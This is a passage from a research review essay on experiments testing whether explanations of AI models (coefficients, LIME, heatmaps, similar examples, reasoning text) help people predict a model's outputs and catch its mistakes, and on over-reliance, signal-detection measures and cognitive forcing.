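Showing people two coefficients made the model easier to predict. Showing eight made it slightly harder, perhaps because few people will multiply and add eight numbers in their heads, and because one of the eight was a puzzling negative weight on the total number of rooms. Both displays moved people's estimates for apartment 12 towards the model's inflated price by about the same amount. So showing the coefficients was enough to make those estimates worse, but it helped people predict the model only when the model was also simple.

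The averages do not fully settle the question. On the researchers' own measure, absolute deviation, the harm on apartment 12 might have depended on the number of features (p = 0.069 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second), so seeing two coefficients may have been somewhat worse than seeing eight. The tests also compare conditions rather than individuals. Someone could use the public data to check whether, within a single condition, the people who predicted the model best also corrected it least. That would test more directly whether knowing a model well makes its errors harder to see.

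### Overload or too much trust?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload, by which they mean overload of visual attention more than of memory. With coefficients competing for their attention, people failed to notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. This would explain why a warning helped, and why the harm vanished when people had looked at every apartment beforehand. It also fits the results for the visible eight-feature model, the busiest of the four displays. In each of the first two experiments, people given that model were the worst at predicting its output and made the largest price errors on ordinary apartments.

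But people who saw eight coefficients took $120,000 off the price of apartment 12, while people who saw two took off $20,000. If overload made the extra bathrooms harder to notice, the eight-coefficient display should have made them hardest to notice. Overload can be the problem only if two coefficients and a constant were enough to cause it and six more coefficients made it no worse.

The obvious alternative explanation is too much trust: people may see a sensible-looking rule and stop questioning its results. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference. Their behaviour fits less well with a general increase in trust. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients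 were worse at correcting the model's big mistakes, even though they strayed slightly further from its predictions on ordinary apartments (F(1,994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). In the third, they gave the model's advice more weight than people who saw no coefficients (F(1,818) = 10.47, p = 0.001), but were no worse at correcting its big mistakes.

Trust in one particular answer is harder to rule out. Someone who sees $350,000 next to "bathrooms" has a reason to think apartment 12 should cost $1.5 million, and may not look for a reason why it shouldn't. The red message would also help with this, because it both pointed out the odd layout and told people to allow for it. The researchers did not measure what people looked at or how they reasoned, and they write only that overload was "seemingly" the cause.

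A small pilot for the third experiment suggests another possibility, that people may start pricing apartments the way the model does. They estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those with the visible two-feature model made first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other people's were, although they hadn't yet seen those predictions (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). They had apparently adopted the model's rates of $350,000 a bathroom and $1,000 a square foot.

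This helps on ordinary apartments, because the model predicted prices better than they did, but it would mislead them on apartment 12. These people had let g replace their own idea of f, which left them with nothing independent to check the model against. If that also happened in the main experiments, knowing the model well contributed to the harm from the two-feature version. It doesn't explain the harm from the eight-feature version well, because people had evidently not learned that version's rule.

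### How far the result reaches

All four experiments tested lay people on one task with one kind of model, and paid them a flat $1 to $2.50 with no bonus for accuracy. The evidence about mistakes comes from three apartments, and the strongest evidence comes from two that were invented. An invented apartment has no sale price, so the researchers had to assume that the model's prediction was too high. That assumption is safe for three bathrooms in 726 square feet, but without a sale price nobody can say how much participants should have corrected the prediction.

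All three mistakes were also overestimates with the same cause. The model underpriced one of the ten "ordinary" apartments by about $530,000, which was nearly as large an error in dollars as the one on apartment 11, though much smaller as a share of the price. The researchers did not treat it as a test of error detection. We can't tell from the experiments whether visible coefficients make people worse at catching a mistake that doesn't come from an odd-looking input.

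Seeing a model's coefficients can still help people find its errors. The researchers saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed apartment 12 to exploit this. They had time and were looking for a weakness, while the participants had twelve prices to estimate and no particular reason to suspect the formula.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested a related question by asking 796 Mechanical Turk workers to compare ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and pick the one in each pair they expected to be more accurate. The researchers tested every model on New York listings, but had trained one of each pair on Los Angeles listings, which made it worse. Workers saw bar charts of between one and 19 features. Showing fewer features had no detectable effect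 on their choices (estimate 0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06), although one might expect it to make a model easier to grasp.

Few of the explanations helped much. Workers chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time with SHAP and 54.8 per cent with a placebo chart of random weights. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict a model may be a poor proxy for the ability to judge it. But their workers judged whole models, not single predictions, and all of them saw some kind of chart. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether hiding the coefficients helps people notice when a model overprices a one-bedroom apartment because of its three bathrooms.

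## Do tests of prediction and tests of error detection favour the same explanations?

The apartment experiments varied how much people could see of one kind of model. Most researchers instead compare methods of explanation, usually with a single test. One test may not be enough, because the few studies that measured both how well people predict a model and how well they catch its mistakes give little reason to expect the same method to be best for both. Even two tests of prediction can rank the same methods differently.

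### Two experiments on prediction alone

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In one of two tasks, a model judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive. In the other, it judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. They never saw an explanation of a case they had to predict, so no explanation could give away the answer. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's answer to an altered case, first without an explanation of its original answer and then with one. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement between rounds to the explanations,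 although the students also saw all the other material a second time.

They compared five methods. LIME gave each word or personal detail a weight. Anchor looked for a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. The prototype method used a different model, which classifies each case by its closest match among a set of typical examples, and showed people that match. The decision-boundary method showed a short series of edits, the last of which changes the model's answer. The fifth method showed the other four together.

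LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with both tests combined (95 per cent interval roughly 2 to 20). Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with both datasets combined (1 to 18). No other comparison showed a clear gain, and the composite display added only 0.3 points on the income data. Even the two gains need some caution, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance if no explanation had any effect.

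The two tests also ranked the methods differently. Prototypes came first in the counterfactual test and last in the forward test, where accuracy fell by 2.6 points. LIME came first in the forward test and fourth in the counterfactual test. The intervals are wide enough for these differences to be noise, but Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case. In the forward test, the students had to remember what they had learned, which some found difficult.

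An accurate explanation can fail to help, as happened with one film review. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the rule for that rating. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and did not indicate that the new rating would be negative. After people saw explanations, only seven of 13 responses to this item were correct, and no method improved on the earlier round.

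Perhaps people need more contact with a model than 16 examples allow. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 people experiment with models that detect fake hotel reviews. Participants guessed the model's answer to a review, then edited the text to make the model less confident. They saw its answer and confidence change as they typed, and most groups also saw highlights on the words that influenced its answer. A test review without highlights followed every two practice reviews. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model respond to about 225 different texts.

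People who saw explanations still didn't predict the models any better. With BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, people guessed the model's answer correctly 57.1 per cent of the time without explanations, 56.4 per cent with LIME, and 56.6 per cent with integrated gradients, another kind of feature importance. The best group reached 60.5 per cent, which was not significantly higher. Even the coefficients of a logistic regression, which many researchers consider easy to interpret, made no clear difference (54.5 per cent against 53.1).

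Participants may have been judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting BERT's answers. People can tell fake reviews from real ones about 60 per cent of the time, and BERT was right about 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to BERT's, people who gave their own opinion would have matched its answers about 58 per cent of the time.

The editing exercise did show that some participants had learned something about BERT. One group practised with highlights and a list of 40 telltale words, both taken from a simpler model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. In the test reviews, this group got BERT to change its answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.4 per cent for people who had practised without explanations. Yet the same group guessed BERT's answers correctly only 55.7 per cent of the time. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn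 a few of a model's associations without learning how it combines them. (Neither this experiment nor Hase and Bansal's tested whether people could notice a mistake the model had already made.)

### Guessing the AI's answer or making the decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same two types of explanation on a prediction task and a decision task. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered, and was right about 18 of the plates. Its explanation was four photographs of similar plates with known fat content for half of the plates, and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

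In one experiment, 183 people guessed what the AI would answer. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI help.

People guessed the AI's answer correctly 64 per cent of the time with either type of explanation. In the decision task, when the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who saw ingredients (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, the figures were 78 and 81 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

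The tie may only mean that the test was too confusing or too noisy to separate a better explanation from a worse one. People who were guessing the AI's answer also saw the true fat content of each plate, so they could have matched the AI on 75 per cent of the plates by ignoring the explanations and always giving the correct answer. They scored 11 points below that. For the decision experiment, Buçinca and colleagues don't report how people who saw only the recommendation did when it was wrong, so similar plates may have helped people catch errors, or ingredient lists may have made them worse at it.

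The researchers attribute the different results to attention. People have to read an explanation to guess an AI's answer from it, but someone making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers also asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud, which makes explanations harder to skip. Eight of the 11 preferred similar plates, as did most people in the guessing experiment, whereas most people who made the decisions silently preferred ingredient lists. This fits the attention account, but a sample of 11 people, most of them graduate students, isn't enough to establish it. Many of the 11 said that similar plates made errors easier to identify, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw similar plates, the reverse of the result from the larger experiment.

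Examples have also done well in other decision experiments. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that example-based explanations reduced over-reliance and feature-based ones didn't. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* tested advice on mushroom picking and found that showing the most similar known cases improved decisions more than showing heatmaps or named concepts. Together with Hase and Bansal's results on prototypes, these findings are limited evidence that examples help people both predict a model and detect its mistakes. The studies used different tasks, models and kinds of example, and prototypes helped in only one of the two prediction tests.

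In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) measured three abilities in each participant: understanding the model, recognising when it is uncertain, and calibrated trust, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 people to predict whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

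For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final prediction. Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw one of four types: feature importance (how much each feature matters to the model in general), feature contribution (how much each feature pushed that prediction up or down), similar past cases, or a counterfactual (a change to the case that would have altered the prediction). Afterwards, according to Chen and colleagues, participants answered questions about the model, including which feature influenced it most, how changing one feature would affect its prediction, and what it would predict for a given profile.

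*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that feature contribution achieved more of the three goals than the other types in the reoffending task, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. In the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the goals. Given Chen and colleagues' theorems, we would expect explanations to help little with trust when people know nothing about forests. Explanations could still have taught those people to predict the model, but many failed at that too. The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, adds a third experiment and a more complex model, and feature contribution again did best on the task people knew more about.

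### Finding the model's choice and finding the right answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each, using models that identify birds or everyday objects in photographs. Two of the four explanation methods tested, GradCAM and BagNet, use heatmaps to highlight the parts of a photograph that count towards the model's answer. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the photograph to small patches from the training photographs.

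In the main test, people saw an explanation for each of four possible answers to the same photograph, with the names of the answers hidden. They picked the answer they thought was correct, and those who saw heatmaps also picked the one they thought the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time on either question.

The most informative results are for birds that the model got wrong. With GradCAM, people identified the model's choice 53.6 per cent of the time but the right species only 26.4 per cent of the time, which is about what guessing would give. With BagNet, the figures were 30.0 and 32.0 per cent. GradCAM was therefore much better at showing people what the model had chosen, but it didn't make them any better at finding the right species. BagNet's lead in finding the right species is small enough to be chance, given 50 people in each group. BagNet should have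 been the easier model to read, because it always chooses the answer with the strongest heatmap, but people had trouble telling which of the four heatmaps was strongest.

When the model was right, its choice was also the right answer, and people with GradCAM scored about 70 per cent on both questions. If a test contained mostly such cases, a person who could only recognise the model's choice would therefore seem good at finding the right answer.

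Kim and colleagues left out the species' names to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. This put the participants in much the same position as Chen and colleagues' alien. A birdwatcher who knew the names might notice that a heatmap had highlighted an irrelevant part of the bird, and Kim and colleagues recommend testing explanations with such experts.

In a separate test, people saw one prediction at a time and judged whether it was correct. With GradCAM, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the right predictions about birds and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 5 points. With BagNet, the gap was 18 points. So GradCAM, which better revealed the model's choice, was worse at helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones. For everyday objects, however, the gap was 16 points with GradCAM and 2 with BagNet, although the two methods were about equally good at revealing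 the model's choice when it was wrong. A method's ranking in HIVE evidently depends partly on the photographs.

The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may partly reflect how Kim and colleagues presented them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. The displays also sorted the patches by class and hid the scores for how strongly each one matched, which is not how such models reach their answers. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoTree takes up to 10 steps to reach an answer, and participants judged only the last two.

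### The results together

An empty cell means the study did not measure that ability. For HIVE, the prediction column gives the share of the model's wrong predictions for which people correctly identified the model's choice. Its error column gives results from the test in which people saw one prediction at a time.

| Study | Explanation | Predicting the model | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
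| Hase and Bansal | LIME, income data | +11.3 points | |
| Hase and Bansal | Prototypes, counterfactual test | +9.5 points | |
| Hase and Bansal | Anchor, decision boundary, composite | No clear effect | |
| Arora and colleagues | LIME, integrated gradients, coefficients | No clear effect | |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Similar plates | 64% correct | 63% correct when the AI was wrong |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Ingredient lists | 64% correct | 48% correct when the AI was wrong |
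| Wang and Yin | Feature contribution, reoffending | Best of four types over the three goals combined | Best of four types over the three goals combined |
| Wang and Yin | Four types, forests | No benefit from many types | No benefit from many types |
| Kim and colleagues | GradCAM, birds | 53.6% | Accepted 72.4% of right and 67.2% of wrong predictions |
| Kim and colleagues | BagNet, birds | 30.0% | Accepted 75.6% of right and 57.6% of wrong |
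| Kim and colleagues | GradCAM, objects | 35.6% | Accepted 70.8% of right and 55.2% of wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | BagNet, objects | 34.0% | Accepted 66.0% of right and 64.4% of wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | ProtoPNet, birds | | Accepted 73.2% of right and 53.6% of wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | ProtoTree, birds | | Accepted 66.0% of right and 62.8% of wrong |

Only feature contribution comes close to leading in both columns, and only on a task that people felt they knew something about. The table doesn't show that the two abilities conflict, either. GradCAM and BagNet reverse order between the columns on birds but not on objects, and Buçinca and colleagues found a difference in one column and none in the other.

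There is little other evidence. Of the 32 studies that Chen and colleagues surveyed in 2022, only about six measured both how well people could predict the model and how well they could recognise its errors. The apartment experiments, Buçinca and colleagues' study, Wang and Yin's, and HIVE are four of them. Work from 2025 and 2026 has hardly added to the number. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared explanations based on examples, features, rules and counterfactuals, but it studied people's decisions. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 results on self-explanations concern prediction and came from automated simulators.

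### Why people's ratings predict neither

People's ratings of explanations may not show which ones help them predict a model, though collecting ratings would take far less work than running either test. Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model had answered as it did. LIME and the composite display got the highest ratings on both datasets, yet the composite had no clear effect on prediction. On the income data, the researchers estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so the true relationship could be modest or absent.

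Ratings were no better a guide to error detection. Of the people who made decisions about food, 63 per cent preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65 per cent trusted it more, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes. Of those who guessed the AI's answers, 62 per cent preferred the AI that showed similar plates, even though it didn't help them guess any better.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people's preferences depend on effort. People who guessed the AI's answers found lists of ingredients slightly more demanding than examples of similar plates, and liked them less. People who made decisions could avoid that effort by accepting the AI's recommendation, and a list that looked demanding may have made the AI seem more competent to them. The researchers asked about mental effort only in the guessing experiment, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

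A more basic problem is that people rate explanations without knowing what they have missed. They can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. Someone who accepts a wrong answer because the explanation was convincing will probably rate that explanation highly. In HIVE, people rated their understanding of the method at an average of 3.7 out of 5 before the task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once they learned how they had scored. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

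Even so, Kim and colleagues' participants valued explanations highly. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 per cent more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

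## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice, or only accept more advice?

A convincing explanation may lead people to follow an AI more often without making them any better at noticing when it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, their accuracy rises anyway, and the explanation seems to have improved their judgement. Researchers can distinguish better judgement from greater acceptance by measuring separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

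### Accepting more and judging better

Suppose an AI recommends approving or refusing each loan application. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 75 per cent of its right recommendations and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, the officer accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. If p is the AI's accuracy, r the share of right advice accepted and w the share of wrong advice accepted, then

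team accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 75% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 70% | 77% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The officer behaves the same way in both accuracy rows, but the explanations raise the officer's accuracy with the better AI and lower it with the worse one. They make no difference overall when the AI is right 62.5 per cent of the time. Even with the better AI, the officer is right 77 per cent of the time, which is below the 80 per cent the officer would get by copying every recommendation.

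The last row uses a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. It assumes that each recommendation gives the officer an impression of how right it seems. Right recommendations seem more right on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the officer accepts anything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold means accepting more advice of both kinds. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and moving the threshold doesn't change it:

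d′ = Φ⁻¹(r) − Φ⁻¹(w).

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 75 per cent becomes 0.67 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. A d′ of zero means that someone can't tell right advice from wrong. The officer's d′ falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.61, so the explanations mostly lowered the officer's threshold for accepting advice. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other would exaggerate the loss, because that gap shrinks from 25 points to 15.

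A rise in d′ isn't always what an overseer wants, though, because people can get better at telling right advice from wrong without catching more errors. This happens when they accept more of the right advice but just as much of the wrong advice as before.

### When the AI is no better than the person

Explanations seemed to help in the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues list, but the AI was usually far more accurate than the people it advised, so any explanation that got people to agree with it more would have seemed to help. If the AI were right 87 per cent of the time, as in their example of fake hotel reviews, the loan officer's accuracy would rise from about 72 to 82 per cent, even though the officer would be slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

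Bansal and colleagues tested an AI that was about as accurate as its users. They gave 1,626 people recruited online one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering four-option logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They chose 50 reviews of each kind so that the AI was right on 84 per cent of them. In pilot studies, unaided people had scored 87 per cent on beer reviews and 85 per cent on book reviews. On the 20 logic questions, the AI scored 65 per cent and people in the pilot scored 67 per cent. The researchers paid for accuracy, and people judging reviews could not earn the extra bonus for scoring above 90 per cent just by copying the AI. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was right.

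About 100 people completed each condition. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation, which took one of these forms:

- The simplest display highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.
- A two-sided display also highlighted, in another colour, the words that counted towards the opposite answer.
- An adaptive display showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median, and one side otherwise.

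LIME chose the highlights for the reviews, but one group saw an adaptive display with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. The explanations for the logic questions were all short arguments that a researcher had condensed from a test-preparation book, or had written when the book didn't explain an answer.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding the simplest highlights gave 88 per cent, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). In the other two tasks, people with AI advice again beat both the AI and people working alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone. The adaptive display didn't help either, and the hand-picked phrases were no better than LIME's.

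On beer reviews and logic questions, the one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the overall figures don't show this difference. The beer task had 42 right recommendations and eight wrong ones, so the two effects could cancel only if accuracy fell about five times as much on the wrong recommendations as it rose on the right ones. The paper's significance tests cover overall accuracy, not this split, and there were few wrong recommendations.

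Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw the one-sided explanation did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of people in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent in the logic task.

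The confidence score alone was also hard to improve on. In both review tasks, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the half of the cases where it was less confident, so people without explanations already had a useful warning. The adaptive display made people agree less with the AI in those cases. But 18 of the 25 less confident recommendations were right, and someone who doubted one still had to work out the answer.

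Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of those sampled who had seen explanations, 42 per cent mentioned using them, but only 5 per cent mentioned using them for this purpose. Some used the highlights to skim the review faster. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should inform people rather than just convince them. The same concern applies to training methods that can make wrong answers more convincing.

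### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages.

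People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer.

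Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either comparison. The researchers suggest that the field should give both less attention. That may go too far, because the review compared overall performance, which can stay the same when a display leads people to accept more right advice and more wrong advice. The experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in many other ways.

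In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The paper does not report a similar link between explanations and outperforming both the person and the AI, although it does report one between dividing the task and outperforming both.

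We would expect those results if explanations made people follow an AI that outperformed them, but better judgement could also produce larger gains over working alone. The researchers treat the link as exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

### Experiments with newer models

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of the distinction. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars, using photographs, specifications and a recommendation from GPT-5.1. The AI was right about 75 per cent of the cars in the pool. Some participants also saw two separate recommendations, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Independently of this, half the participants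 saw written explanations.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | 68% | 56% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Overall and separate recommendations | 72% | 64% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Overall recommendation, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| Overall and separate recommendations, explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

The four d′ values, calculated from the acceptance rates, are all low, and the differences between them are small enough to be chance, since each is based on about 240 decisions with wrong advice. Accuracy rose by five points from the first display to the last mainly because people accepted more advice, both right and wrong, from an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had accepted each kind of advice at the same rates as before, accuracy would have risen only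 from 55.8 to 56.4 per cent. People could have reached 75 per cent with any of the displays by always following the AI.

In the test that Mishra and colleagues had registered in advance, explanations raised overall accuracy (p = 0.025, one-sided). They increased acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, while rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change well within chance. The separate recommendations reduced rejection of wrong advice more clearly, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent (p = 0.040).

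That harm came from the cars on which the two recommendations agreed. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether they agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as evidence. They rejected 25.0 per cent of wrong advice when they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5 per cent when they couldn't. Both recommendations came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Seeing the recommendations disagree had almost no effect, although the researchers had expected it to serve as a warning.

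In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had reported low confidence. Before answering, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents, difficult science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

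Accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent for people working alone to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it had answered incorrectly (p = 0.213). About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from the 38 per cent of questions the model had answered correctly.

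Xu and colleagues blame over-reliance. They found that people tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. But accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong, unlike in Bansal and colleagues' beer and logic tasks, so the two answers may have helped a little on those questions or not at all. We also can't tell what the explanations contributed, because nobody saw the two answers without them.

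When an explanation is reasoning text, readers may also miss flaws in the explanation itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of a social situation, with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had put one kind of error into the rest. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

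| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | d′ | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

Here d′ compares how often people reported an error in each kind of faulty reasoning with how often they reported one in sound reasoning. By this measure, people were fairly good at spotting contradictions and invented details but about half as good at spotting missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning text the researchers collected from six models. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, and they may sometimes have been right.

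People who caught an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). Missing the error may have kept their trust high, or people who already agreed with the verdict may have read less carefully. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the researchers did not control who noticed. The results do suggest that people lower their trust when they find a flaw, so the difficulty is in finding it. In ordinary use, nobody asks readers whether the reasoning contains an error, so they may well find fewer.

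The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. People reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cases when the language was hedged and in 40.5 per cent when it sounded confident. Park and colleagues interpret this as reduced scrutiny. But these averages evidently include reasoning without errors, since people reported errors in about 58 per cent of the faulty cases. A confident tone may therefore have raised people's threshold for reporting an error, whether or not the reasoning was faulty. The paper does say that the effect was largest for missing steps, and if tone had less effect on reasoning without errors, people also became worse at telling it from faulty reasoning.

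### Evidence that some explanations improve judgement

Some explanations do more than increase agreement. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which feature-importance explanations led people to accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. They correctly describe it as another case in which people caught no more errors, but d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, would have gone up.

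The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is more encouraging for oversight. Its results give a d′ of 1.10 for people who saw similar plates and 0.83 for people who saw lists of ingredients, because the first group rejected more of the wrong advice. The similar plates came with known fat contents, so they gave people some information about the food as well as the AI.

Results across the field are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. They counted seven in which an intervention such as an explanation had a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, who may have had little knowledge with which to judge an explanation.

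### Making people think before they accept

If people accept advice without thinking about it, a better explanation may make no difference. Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people have to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs and found that they reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did.

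The designs had drawbacks. People in the experiment tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also gave more benefit to people high in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. An organisation that introduced cognitive forcing might therefore help the staff who already check the AI's work more than the staff who don't. Bansal and colleagues point out that speed is another drawback, since an AI that gives advice only after the person has solved the problem can't save them the time they spent solving it.

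Less over-reliance isn't proof of better judgement, either. People who become suspicious of everything will reject more wrong advice and more right advice too. The loan officer could go from accepting 90 per cent of right advice and 75 per cent of wrong advice back to 75 and 50 per cent, and d′ would hardly change. With an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy would fall from 77 to 70 per cent. Showing that forcing improves discrimination therefore requires evidence that people still accept good advice.

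Deciding first can also make people cling to their own answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. Teams agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. They rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7 per cent), and more often failed to take up a right suggestion (3.9 per cent). This under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong first answer because, as with the used cars, agreement reassured people when it shouldn't have.

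These players were experts, and many of the AI systems used models from 2024. No group saw the AI's suggestions first, so the low rate of over-reliance may have been due more to the players' skill than to the order of events. The apartment experiment in which people estimated prices first leaves a similar doubt.

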